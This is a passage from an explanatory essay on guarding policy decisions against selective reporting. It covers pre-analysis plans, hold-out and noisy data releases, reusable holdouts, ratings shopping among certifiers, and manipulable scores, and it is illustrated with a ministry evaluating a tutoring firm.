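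For a case small enough to solve by hand, suppose each measure can only come out high or low. A good programme gets a high result 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. Writing attendance first, the limit on false approvals is

0.04 × t(high, high) + 0.16 × t(high, low) + 0.16 × t(low, high) + 0.64 × t(low, low) ≤ 0.05.

If the chances of having each measure are still 90% and 50%, the best plan always approves when both results are high, which uses 4 of the 5 percentage points. It uses the last point by approving one time in 16 when attendance is high and reading is low or missing. A good programme passes 31.5% of the time, or 28.8% if the ministry refuses to decide by lottery. Kasy and Spiess proved that, when a test uses finitely many approval probabilities, the best plan needs at most one that is strictly between 0 and 1.

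They also applied the method to an experiment on how incentives affect effort in a button-pressing task, using forecasts from 208 academics to predict the effects. If a researcher is sure to have data on two incentives, the best plan has a power of 52% and a conventional test 50%. If the researcher has only a 50% chance of getting data on one incentive and a 70% chance for the other, power falls to 32% for the best plan and 26% for the conventional one, which then does best by ignoring the incentive that is less likely to have data. The conventional plan therefore loses little power when the data are certain to arrive, and rather more when they aren't.

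### Choosing a rule for several measures

Most ministries will want a rule that is easier to explain than the output of a linear program. The table compares simple rules for three independent measures (reading, mathematics and attendance). An effect is again 2.5 standard errors.

| Rule fixed in advance | No effect | Effect on all three | Effect on reading only | Effect on attendance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
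| Reading as the one primary measure | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Index with equal weights | 5% | 99.6% | 42% | 42% |
| Fixed order, starting with reading | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| All three must pass | 0.01% | 52% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Any one, at a pass mark of 2.12 | 5% | 96% | 66% | 66% |

Requiring one primary measure is the easiest rule to check, and it works well if the firm knows where its programme helps. If the firm picks the wrong measure, a good programme is no more likely to pass than a useless one.

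**A fixed index** is best for a programme with broad effects. Viviano and colleagues recommended one when several outcomes inform a single decision. The FDA advises care with the choice of components and the effects on each. The firm must also fix the weights in advance. If it can choose any non-negative weights after seeing three results, a useless programme passes about 19% of the time, compared with 14% if it picks the best single measure.

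**A fixed order** lets the firm make further claims without a stricter pass mark. The firm tests reading first, goes on to mathematics only if reading passes, and stops at the first failure. The chance of any false claim stays at 5% because the firm can't make one without passing the first measure that has no effect. If there are effects on all three measures, the firm can claim one on reading 80% of the time, on both reading and mathematics 65% of the time, and on all three 52% of the time. The table row for this method treats a pass on reading as enough for approval.

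**Requiring every measure to pass** suits a ministry that considers each benefit essential. For such a ministry, approving a programme that helps with only two of the three is a false approval, and such a programme passes 3.2% of the time. The rule needs no correction for the number of measures. It loses less power if the measures are positively correlated, but useless programmes also pass more often, though never more than 5% of the time.

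The FDA asks companies to specify in advance all primary and secondary measures and every analysis that will test them. It accepts changes to the plan if the company makes them before analysing the data and corrects for the number of tests.

### Objections to plans

The most serious objection to plans is that they can make researchers miss discoveries. In the table, a firm that named reading has almost no chance of approval if its programme improves only attendance. A planned measure may also turn out to be a poor one. In a study of sleep among poor workers in Chennai, the researchers planned to measure net savings, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, and the researchers concluded that deposits were a better measure.

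Longer plans only partly solve this. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, cite a 159-page plan for a 50-page paper. The plan still did not cover everything, and between 2012 and 2020 researchers registered ten more, totaling another 368 pages, for follow-up work. Supporters also championed plans without any evidence that they make research more credible, as Ofosu and Posner (2023) point out at the start of *Pre-Analysis Plans*, their review of a sample of plans.

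A ministry can follow up an unplanned result by funding a new trial with attendance as the primary measure. The FDA's 2017 draft guidance likewise states that unplanned analyses of failed drug trials can suggest hypotheses for future testing but do not give definitive results. A new trial is expensive, though, and may take years.

When the data already exist, a firm could look at them before writing its plan. Sarfati and Vilfort point to restricted US Census Bureau data, which researchers often can't receive until they have approval for a detailed proposal. An education ministry that holds the school records could likewise withhold them until it receives the plan. If the firm already has the records, the ministry needs a test on data the firm has never seen.

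Vague plans, such as one to measure "engagement", are easier to deal with. As with missing results, the ministry can read the plan in the way least favourable to the firm, and require every measure that fits the description to pass. Firms would then have a reason to be specific.

### Correcting results from outside the plan

In a 2023 survey of experimental economists that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83% supported departures from a plan if researchers disclosed them, and 74% wanted clearer norms for plans. Sarfati and Vilfort offer a way to correct results that come from such departures. The researcher first states the circumstances in which they would have reported the unplanned result, called the deviation set. The correction then compares that result only with others that would have come up in those circumstances.

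Suppose the firm's plan named reading, and the firm now wants to add its attendance result of 1.83. If it would have reported attendance only when the z-statistic was above some value c, the corrected one-sided p-value is

P(Z > 1.83)/P(Z > c).

| Reason for reporting attendance | Value of c | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| An event unrelated to the results | None | 0.034 |
| It was the best of ten independent measures | 1.12, the next best result | 0.26 |
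| It passed | 1.645 | 0.67 |

The full method also covers departures that depend on the planned results, and it gives corrected estimates and confidence intervals. No correction is necessary if the reason for the departure is unrelated to the data, such as a lightning strike or a new statistical method. When Sarfati and Vilfort applied the method to the sleep study, where the researchers had combined two treatments after seeing the results, the correction ranged from zero to economically meaningful, depending on which reason they assumed.

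The method is designed for a researcher who wants to find the truth, but a firm seeking approval would always prefer to give the reason in the top row. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals could agree on a default, such as assuming that researchers report unplanned findings only if they are significant at the 5% level. A ministry could assume the same of a firm unless the firm can document an outside event. An unplanned result would then need a z-statistic above 2.81, which is also the Bonferroni threshold for 20 measures. That threshold would still be too low for a firm that had searched through hundreds of measures.

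### When the policymaker cannot verify the analysis

In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) ask what a journal should do if it cannot check how researchers reached their results. In their model, a researcher sees the true result and can exaggerate it, but incurs a loss that rises with the size of the exaggeration. If the journal uses a sharp pass mark, researchers whose results fall just below it will exaggerate enough to pass.

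The best rule in the model has a higher mark, with a zone below it where the journal publishes at random. Suppose that exaggerating by one standard error harms a researcher twice as much as publication benefits them. With a sharp mark of 1.645, everyone with a true result between 1.145 and 1.645 would exaggerate. The journal might instead publish nothing below 1.4, half of the results at 1.65, and everything above 1.9. Exaggerating by 0.1 within this zone does harm equal to 20% of the benefit of publication and raises the chance of publication by 20 percentage points, so the researcher gains nothing. The journal still tolerates some exaggeration just below the new mark, because many of those results deserve publication. A ministry could imitate the random zone by funding a borderline programme in a random share of schools.

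This works only if exaggeration is costly. A firm that already has ten results can pick the best one at almost no cost, so the zone would have to be extremely wide to remove the temptation.

Jagadeesan and Viviano also found that requiring an experiment with a plan can do more harm than good. If experiments are expensive, the journal has to publish unimportant results to make them worthwhile for researchers, and it may be better off with cheaper studies that researchers can manipulate. This finding compares a costly experiment with an observational study whose costs the researcher has already paid, so it is a weak argument against asking for a plan when the firm is going to run a trial anyway. In their model, the experiment with a plan is better whenever its cost doesn't force the journal to publish more than it would like.

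### Selective disclosure with unlimited data

The models so far involve sampling noise, but *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows that plans would still be needed even with a dataset large enough to eliminate it. In this model, the policymaker sees exact figures for the whole population, but the researcher decides which figures to disclose.

An example adapted from Rosenthal involves 1,000 pupils, some of whom received tutoring. The tutoring was not assigned at random, and stronger pupils were more likely to get it.

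| Pupils | Tutored pupils who passed an exam | Untutored pupils who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Weaker | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| All | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Suppose pupils within each group were assigned to tutoring at random. The full table then shows that 12.5% of all pupils would pass with tutoring and 25% without it, so the ministry should reject the programme. If the firm discloses only the bottom row, tutoring seems to double the pass rate.

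A cautious ministry might suspect that something is missing and compare the worst cases. At worst, none of the untutored pupils would have passed with tutoring, so there would be 100 passes out of 1,000. Without tutoring, the worst case is 50 passes. The ministry would therefore choose tutoring, even after allowing for what it couldn't see.

The firm can get the same result by hiding only how many of the stronger untutored pupils passed. The ministry then knows that tutoring gives 12.5%, but the worst case without tutoring is zero. Rosenthal proved that in standard models of treatment effects, a researcher can get such a policymaker to choose any treatment by hiding at most one independent piece of information. This holds even if the policymaker knows what the researcher wants. It also holds if they know how pupils came to be tutored, so a randomised trial gives no protection if the firm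 can hide results from the untutored group.

The result depends on how the policymaker handles uncertainty. Rosenthal's policymaker assumes the worst about every option, so hiding data about the alternative makes the firm's programme look better. Under Kasy and Spiess's rule, the policymaker instead assumes whatever is worst for the firm. Here, the ministry would assume that all the stronger untutored pupils had passed. The pass rate without tutoring would then be 50%, and the ministry would reject the programme. A plan for such a study should therefore list the comparison groups and background characteristics that the firm must report, as well as the outcome.

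## Testing on data the proposer has not seen

A plan protects the ministry only if the firm writes it before seeing the data. If the firm already has the school records, the ministry can let it search them freely and then test its chosen measure on other pupils, whose records the ministry has kept back. Statisticians call these records a hold-out sample. The firm has to name its measure before this test, so a lucky result in the data it searched doesn't help it pass. A useless programme passes 5% of the time however many measures the firm looked at, so the ministry doesn't need to know the number.

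Holding out data leaves a smaller sample for the final test. Suppose the ministry splits the tutoring trial in half, with 100 pupils per group in each part. The programme affects only attendance, by an amount that would be 2.5 standard errors in the full trial. Attendance comes out best of ten independent measures in the firm's half 60% of the time, and when it does, it passes in the ministry's half 55% of the time. Including a few lucky passes on other measures, the programme passes 35% of the time overall. If the ministry knew there were ten measures, it could instead use all the data with a Bonferroni correction, and the programme would pass 49% of the time. A hold-out is therefore most useful when the ministry doesn't know how many measures the firm chose from.

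### A search for the cause of a disease

Echenique and He use a three-party model to study another way of keeping data back, in which the data owner publishes every record but adds random errors.

- **The data owner** has records on N people. They show whether each person has a disease (the outcome) and the values of infinitely many yes-or-no variables, such as genetic variants. One variable is the true cause and matches the outcome for everyone.
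- **The proposer** studies the published data and names one variable as the cause.
- **The policymaker** checks that variable against the original records and adopts the proposal if it matches the outcome for all N people. The check is mechanical, and the policymaker makes no other choice.

An informed proposer, whom Echenique and He call a maven, has narrowed the cause down to two equally likely candidates. One is the true cause, and the other is a red herring, which seemed plausible in theory but has the opposite value to the outcome for every person. Every other variable is irrelevant and matches any one person's outcome with probability one half. A share h of proposers are uninformed. An uninformed proposer, or hacker, has no idea what the cause is.

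A proposer receives w if the variable they name is the true cause, plus 1 − w if that variable passes. The weight w reflects how much the proposer cares about being right, perhaps to protect a long-run reputation. It can take any value for uninformed proposers but must exceed one half for informed ones, who might otherwise name an irrelevant variable that is more likely to pass. The data owner receives 1 if the true cause passes, −1 if any other variable passes, and 0 if the proposed variable fails.

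If the owner publishes exact data, an uninformed proposer always passes. An infinite menu always contains irrelevant variables that match for all N people, and the policymaker checks the same records. The chance that the uninformed proposer's variable is the true cause is zero. Informed proposers also pass, because they can immediately use the exact data to identify which candidate is the red herring. The owner's average payoff is (1 − h) − h, or 1 − 2h. The highest possible average payoff is 1 − h, which requires every informed proposer to pass and every uninformed one to fail.

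### Noise as bait

Suppose the owner flips each entry of each variable with probability q, at most one half, before publishing the data, but leaves the outcomes unchanged. Everyone knows q, and the policymaker still uses the original records. The flipping affects the two kinds of proposer very differently.

1. For an irrelevant variable, both values are equally likely before and after the flipping. If a published entry matches the outcome, the original entry does so with probability 1 − q. If the published entry doesn't match, the original matches with probability only q.
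2. An uninformed proposer therefore does best by naming a variable that matches for everyone in the published data. The chance that all N original entries match as well is (1 − q)^N.
3. An informed proposer names whichever candidate has more matches. The true cause starts with N matches and loses one with each flip, while the red herring starts with none and gains one with each flip. The red herring comes out ahead only if more than half of the 2N entries flip. If exactly N flip, the proposer has to guess.

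If B is the number of flips among the 2N entries, the informed proposer errs with probability

P(B > N) + ½ × P(B = N).

With five people and q = 0.2, an uninformed proposer passes with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. The informed proposer's ten entries contain more than five flips 0.64% of the time and exactly five flips 2.64% of the time, so the chance of an error is 0.64% plus half of 2.64%, or about 2%. An error means a missed discovery rather than a false approval, because the red herring never passes the check.

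Echenique and He call a variable a bait if it matches perfectly in the published data but not in the original. In the example, 67% of the irrelevant variables that seem to match perfectly are baits. Uninformed proposers know this but cannot tell which variables are baits. A single flipped entry can create a bait, and someone who searches infinitely many variables is sure to find some. Misleading a proposer who compares only two candidates takes at least N flips. This is why a very small amount of noise reduces false approvals while doing almost no harm to informed proposers.

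### How much noise to add

The owner's average payoff is the share of all proposers who are informed and pass minus the share who are uninformed and pass. Echenique and He found that it is highest at

q* = [h / ((1 − h) × C(2N − 1, N))]^(1/(N − 1)),

where C(2N − 1, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from 2N − 1. If the formula gives more than one half, the best q is one half, which makes the published variables pure noise.

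| Share of uninformed proposers | Best noise, 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 20% | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 30% | 27% | 26% |

The best noise level rises with the number of uninformed proposers. Echenique and He also state that it falls as the dataset grows, but their formula gives this result only in the bottom row. They observe in their proof that both the number in square brackets and the power 1/(N − 1) fall as N grows. But a smaller power makes a number below 1 larger, and this can outweigh the fall in the bracketed number. In every row the best noise level eventually approaches 25%.

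With five people and 20% uninformed proposers, the best noise level raises the owner's payoff from 0.60 to 0.72, where the maximum is 0.80. With 20 people and 25% noise, an uninformed proposer passes 0.3% of the time and an informed one fails 0.04% of the time. Echenique and He proved that the payoff approaches 1 − h as the dataset grows, so no other method could do better in the limit.

### Noise and stricter tests

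A stricter pass mark alone doesn't prevent this kind of search, because with exact data the uninformed proposer's match is already perfect. Echenique and He let the owner choose both the noise and the number of matches required to pass. The owner does best by requiring a match for everyone and using the same noise level as before. With five people and q = 0.2, accepting four matches out of five would raise an uninformed proposer's chance of passing from 33% to 74%. It wouldn't help informed proposers, since the true cause already matches everyone. Echenique and He conclude that noise and stricter significance levels complement each other.

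Real causes are rarely perfect predictors. In the version published in 2024, Echenique and He allow the true cause to match the outcome for only some people, and make the red herring unrelated to the outcome instead of its opposite. In their example there are 100 people, the cause matches each person's outcome with probability 95%, the policymaker requires 90 matches, and q is 15%. About 90% of the variables that match perfectly in the published data are then baits, while an informed proposer fails about 1% of the time. Nearly all of those failures happen because the true cause has fewer than 90 matches in the original data, so they would happen without the noise too.

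The noise has to exceed the share of mismatches the policymaker tolerates. If q were only 5% in this example, an uninformed proposer's variable would match about 95 people in the original data and usually pass. Echenique and He's general result also needs a fairly large dataset. If 10% of proposers are uninformed, it guarantees that 15% noise is better than none with at least 1,016 people, though noise may well help with fewer.

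### Noise compared with a hold-out

The owner could instead publish some records exactly and keep the rest as a hold-out. In the simplest version of the model, this works better than adding noise. With five people, the owner can publish one person's record and hold back four. One exact record is enough for an informed proposer to rule out the red herring, so the error rate falls from 2% to zero. An uninformed proposer can match the published record but has only a (1/2)^4, or about 6%, chance of passing the check on the other four people, compared with a 33% chance of passing under the noise.

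The case for noise is stronger when the owner cannot easily divide the data. The records may be successive days in a time series or members of a social network, so the published part reveals something about the rest. Echenique and He prove in a working paper that a small amount of noise still helps when the observations depend on one another, as long as every pattern of values is possible. However, the benefit can be tiny. If a variable nearly always has the same value on all five days, an uninformed proposer who finds a perfect match at q = 0.2 can be about 99.9% sure that the match is real.

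Another argument for adding noise is that some agencies already do it. The US Census Bureau adds noise to protect people's privacy, including in the 2020 Census data. Such an agency may have to give up little more to protect against uninformed searching as well.

### When noise fails

**The proposer may obtain the original data.** Even an uninformed proposer always passes the test if it has the exact records. Schools hold the original attendance registers, so a tutoring firm that works closely with them may already have the data the ministry is trying to withhold.

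The same thing happens gradually if the owner publishes the data several times, with new noise each time. At q = 0.2, a variable that matches for all five people in one release passes 33% of the time. This rises to 74% if it matches in two independent releases and 93% if it matches in three. Echenique and He consider an owner who must publish the data used for each check and so tests each proposal on a new noisy release. In one of their examples, an uninformed proposer's best guess about the original data is right 1% of the time at first, but more than 65% of the time after four releases. The owner then does best to publish the exact data.

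Noise harms other users. Suppose a genetic variant is 10 percentage points more common among patients than among healthy people. With q = 0.2, the published data show a gap of only 6 points on average. A researcher who knows q can correct the estimate, but needs at least 2.8 times as many people to make it as precise as an estimate from data without noise.

**An informed proposer may have many candidates.** The table shows how often such a proposer names the true cause with 20 people and 25% noise, assuming the other candidates are unrelated to the outcome.

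| Candidates | Names the true cause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 41% |

Without noise, the figure would be above 99.9% in all three rows. An owner who expects informed proposers to have long lists should therefore add less noise and accept that more uninformed ones will pass. With two candidates, Echenique and He proved that some noise is still worthwhile if the share of uninformed proposers exceeds (N + 1)/(2^(N+1) + N + 1). This threshold is 8.6% for five people and 0.5% for ten.

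The main idea also holds under some more realistic assumptions. Echenique and He simulated a dataset with 20 observations and 20 variables, where three of the variables and random error determined the outcome. Uninformed proposers ran all 1,140 regressions with three variables and named the best, while informed ones compared two. When 20% of proposers were uninformed, some noise was again better than none. But the model leaves out proposers who already have a story and look for evidence to support it. A firm that would claim an effect on attendance whatever the data showed is not searching, so it cannot fall for a bait.

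### Repeated submissions

The analysis so far assumes that each proposer submits once. In the example with five people and q = 0.2, if an uninformed proposer can submit five different variables, at least one passes 86% of the time. Repeated submissions also weaken an ordinary hold-out, and they weaken it more if the ministry reports detailed results.

Suppose the firm's pupil survey has 100 independent questions, and tutoring affects none of them. The firm asks the ministry for the hold-out z-statistic on every question. About 50 will favour the programme by chance, with an average z-statistic of 0.8. The firm then submits an index of those 50 questions, whose z-statistic on the same hold-out averages 50 × 0.8/√50, or about 5.6. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests sets the pass mark at only 3.29. The correction is valid only if the firm chose every test in advance, but it designed the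 last one using the results of the others.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this problem with simulated data. They created 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, and split the observations into a training set and a hold-out of 10,000 each. An analyst selected 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a rule for predicting the label. The rule seemed to be right more than 63% of the time on the hold-out, but on new data it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

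Their remedy, the reusable hold-out, limits what the analyst learns from each question. The version they call Thresholdout works as follows.

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of labels that a rule predicts correctly.
2. The algorithm computes the average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that this result roughly holds up.
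4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hold-out result with more random noise, and deducts one unit from a budget.
5. When the budget is exhausted, it stops answering.

With Thresholdout, the analyst in the simulation no longer mistook noise for a pattern. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good rule.

The questions that use up this hold-out are mainly those whose training results don't hold up. The number of questions whose results do hold up can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out, while the number whose results don't can grow almost as fast as the square of that size. The guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one population, and its constants make the required hold-out far too large for a ministry. Suppose there are 100 questions, the training results for up to ten of them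 may fail to hold up, and all the answers must be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The hold-out then needs almost 14 million people. The simulation used much looser settings, which worked, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Reporting only pass or fail

A ministry that only has to approve or reject can reveal even less. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method in which the proposer may search the other data in any way but learns only whether each submission passes on the hold-out, not its z-statistic or how close it came to passing.

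If the firm must stop after its first pass, an ordinary Bonferroni correction is enough. The firm makes each later submission only if all the earlier ones have failed, so it could have written the whole list in advance by assuming that each would fail. With at most s submissions, each tested at level p, the chance of a false approval is at most s × p. The table holds this bound at 5%. The last column shows the hold-out size needed for an 80% chance of passing on one measure whose true effect would be 2.5 standard errors in the usual trial.

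| Submissions allowed | Pass mark | Pupils per group in the hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 380 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 720 |

Testing a thousand submissions requires a hold-out less than four times as large as testing one. The required size grows faster if the firm may continue after a pass, because it can then respond to different patterns of passes and failures. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that if the firm stops after k passes, the chance of any false approval is at most s^k × p, where s is the number of submissions and p is the level of each test. To keep this bound at 5% with 20 submissions and two passes, each test would need a level of 0.0125%, which means a pass mark of about 3.66.

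The ministry also has to count submissions from every firm that shares the hold-out, since one firm can learn from another's failures. If most submissions are sound, the ministry can instead retire the hold-out after a certain number of failures. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest this for journals that publish many papers on the same public dataset. The journals would withhold part of the data and use it only to check papers that had already passed review.

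Some evidence suggests that reuse does less harm in practice than in these examples. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes machine learning competitions as another setting where the problem arises. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, and found little sign that repeated submissions had substantially inflated the public results. The final rankings came from a separate test set that the organisers used only once, so competitors had little to gain from fitting chance patterns in the public hold-out. A firm has a much stronger incentive to do so if it can win approval on a reused hold-out.

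### Bias that fresh data do not remove

A hold-out removes the advantage of luck because the sampling noise in the firm's data is independent of the noise in the ministry's. But it is unlikely to remove measure bias. If teachers rate tutored pupils generously in one half of the data, they probably do so in the other half too.

Suppose the firm has ten independent measures of a useless programme, and their biases have a standard deviation of τ = 0.1. If the firm picks and tests its best measure on the same 200 pupils per group, the programme passes 73% of the time, as calculated earlier. If the ministry tests the firm's choice on another 200 pupils per group, the programme still passes about 33% of the time. The rate would be 12% for a measure chosen without looking at any data, but it is higher here because measures with upward bias are more likely to look best in the firm's search. With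 20,000 pupils per group in both samples, the firm can identify the measures with upward bias almost perfectly, and the useless programme passes more than 99% of the time.

The check in Echenique and He's model has the same weakness. If doctors test carriers of a well-known variant more often, they will diagnose the disease more often in carriers, and the original records will seem to confirm that the variant causes it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a similar criticism of machine learning test sets, that researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the data and so score better than their abilities justify.

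To guard against bias as well as luck, the ministry needs hold-out data measured differently from the firm's. Having the same teachers rate new pupils would not be enough, but teachers who don't know which pupils received tutoring could rate the new pupils instead.

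## When the proposer chooses the certifier or can alter the score

If the ministry wants an outside specialist to measure and certify the programme, it has to decide who picks the specialist. If the firm does, the original problem returns, because the firm can commission several certifiers and publish the most favourable verdict, just as it could choose among measures. Economists call this ratings shopping, after bond issuers who choose among rating agencies.

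### Honest raters and inflated ratings

In a column about their 2009 research, Skreta and Veldkamp argue that bond ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis because that was when the assets became more complex. Issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. Agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. Their forecasts differ more for a complex asset, which puts the highest one further above the true value.

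The same thing can happen with tutoring. Suppose three certifiers rate programmes from 0 to 100, each with an independent normal error that averages zero. The ministry approves anything rated above 60, and the firm's programme deserves a 50. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

| Standard deviation of each certifier's error | Average rating, best of three | Passes with one certifier | Passes with best of three |
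|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 54.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 58.5 | 16% | 40% |
| 20 | 66.9 | 31% | 67% |

The example also suggests why shopping might stay rare for years and then spread. A second certifier raises the expected best rating by 0.56 standard deviations, and a third adds another 0.28. If each certificate costs as much as two extra points are worth to the firm, it will buy only one when the standard deviation is 2, because a second would add 1.1 points, but it will buy all three when the standard deviation is 10.

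As with other selected results, if a ministry knew that every firm bought three ratings and reported the highest, it could subtract the average inflation from each reported score. If some firms bought only one rating, this correction would be unfair to them.

The inflation from shopping depends on how much the certifiers disagree, which can be much less than how wrong they are. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because they all use the same records, the inflation in the third row falls from 8.5 points to 4.2, but the error they share remains. After the crisis, the president of the agency Standard & Poor's told Congress that its historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things could get. If rival agencies rely on similar data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

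### Competition and trusting investors

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) studied agencies that may also misreport what they find. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and each agency gets a private signal about its quality. The agency shows the issuer its report and collects a fee only if the issuer publishes it. Trusting investors take ratings at face value and draw no conclusion from a missing one. Other investors understand the incentives.

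An agency that knowingly calls a bad investment good will lose its future business if the investment defaults. Suppose its signals are right 80% of the time and bad investments default 40% of the time. The chance of a default after a bad signal is then 32%. If future business is worth £5 million, misreporting costs the agency £1.6 million on average, so it will not misreport for a fee of £1 million. If bad investments default only 20% of the time during a boom, the expected cost falls to £800,000, and the agency will give everything a good rating. A boom may also bring in more trusting investors, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer and raises the fee an agency can charge.

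An issuer can shop for ratings even when the agencies are truthful. If two agencies' signals are each right 80% of the time, one report is good and the other bad in 32% of cases. The two reports then cancel out, so the investment has a 50% chance of being good. If the issuer publishes only the good report, trusting investors will think the chance is 80%. They buy too much, and the issuer can set a price so high that better-informed investors buy nothing.

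Bolton and colleagues proved that, with enough trusting investors, two truthful agencies produce a worse outcome overall than one truthful agency. The second agency gives the issuer another chance to find a good report, and much of the extra information never reaches investors. Two truthful agencies are better than a single one that inflates its ratings. But in a two-period version, where an agency's reputation is worth whatever it can earn in the second period, a single agency always produces a better outcome than two.

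Evidence from real ratings fits these models but doesn't show how much of the inflation comes from shopping. A president of Moody's said that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", and that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal but were not hired to rate it. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. This could reflect either shopping or agencies lowering their standards to win business. In another 2009 study they cite, Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own models, usually upwards, which suggests that the inflation came from the agencies rather than from issuers choosing among them. Knapp and Stelzeneder mention a 2012 study by Jiang and co-authors, who found that issuer-paid ratings tended to be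 higher than investor-paid ones. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to see the ratings that issuers declined to publish.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

With a single certifier, the proposer cannot choose among verdicts, but the ministry may not learn much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

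A simple example shows why. Suppose a programme's value to a ministry is equally likely to be anywhere from −£1 million to £1 million. The ministry pays what it expects the programme to be worth, or nothing if it expects a loss. The certifier can offer one of two services.

- **It reveals the exact value.** A firm buys the certificate only if its programme is worth more than the fee. The best fee is £500,000, which a quarter of firms will pay. The certifier earns £125,000 per firm in the market.
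- **It reveals only whether the value is above zero.** A certified programme is worth £500,000 on average, so every firm with a positive value will pay a fee of just under £500,000. That is half of all firms, and the certifier earns almost £250,000 per firm.

The second service earns twice as much because firms with mediocre programmes will pay to be grouped with the best ones. It also takes nearly all the value that the programmes create. The ministry avoids harmful programmes but cannot distinguish one worth £10,000 from one worth £900,000. This doesn't matter if the ministry will approve any programme with a positive value. If it needs a value of at least £600,000, perhaps because its budget is limited, the certificate is not enough to identify which programmes qualify.

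Lizzeri also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the example, a rival could offer exact certificates at a lower fee. Firms with the best programmes would switch, lowering the average value of the programmes left behind and giving the next-best firms a reason to switch too.

This result differs from the one about competing rating agencies because the assumptions differ. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a rule for what they reveal, and buyers interpret it correctly. Bolton and colleagues' agencies don't commit to a rule, the issuer can suppress their reports, and some investors don't notice. A ministry should therefore welcome more certifiers only if it can see which ones the firm used.

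The ministry's own information matters too. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) found that a monopoly certifier will reveal ranked levels of quality, instead of as little as possible, if buyers have noisy estimates of their own. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. It also found that a public authority could make the market more informative, and reduce spending on tests, by raising the standard for a pass. A monopoly certifier would also set a higher standard, but to increase its revenue, and fewer sellers would take the test. A ministry that relies on pass/fail certificates should therefore set the standard itself.

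### Higher stakes and less informative scores

Even with one certifier and one published score, the firm may be able to alter the score, as when it telephoned parents to raise attendance. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulation, everyone shifts the measure by the same amount, so a statistician can subtract the shift. This fails if some people are better at manipulation than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed in *Muddled Information* that as the stakes rise, a score reveals more about people's ability to manipulate it and less about what they would have done with nothing at stake.

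Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), asks how a policymaker should respond. Suppose the ministry pays each firm an amount that rises by β for every extra point of score. The firm's score is

x = η + βγ,

where η is its natural score, which it would get without manipulation, and γ is its gaming ability. The ministry wants the payment to match η. It can subtract the average amount of manipulation, but not the differences between firms. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error in the payments is

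(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences, and the second is the error from rewarding manipulation.

| Weight on the score (β) | Share of the variation in scores that is real | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A ministry that estimated the weight before anyone had a reason to manipulate the scores would choose 1, and would do no better than if it had ignored them. If it then kept re-estimating the weight from new data, it would end up at 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes the weight. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because firms then manipulate less and their scores are more accurate. But the ministry has to commit to it. Once firms have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their scores will give a weight of 0.74, and a ministry that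 switches to that weight will bring the manipulation back.

Manipulation may be useful to the policymaker, although Frankel and Kartik assume it is not. The working paper *Stakes and Signals* examined a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same test either to evaluate their schools or to compete for places at the country's top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when admission was at stake, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university. Students who prepare for an exam may also have qualities that help at university. A ministry should worry more about ways of raising scores that are unrelated to merit, such as coaching pupils on the exact questions.

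### A pass mark above the real standard

A ministry that must approve or reject cannot just put less weight on the score. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out the best test for this case. One of their examples is car emissions testing, where manufacturers have installed devices that reduce a vehicle's emissions only during tests. In the model, the proposer can secretly replace the true value with a false one, at a cost that rises with the distance between them. The policymaker knows this cost.

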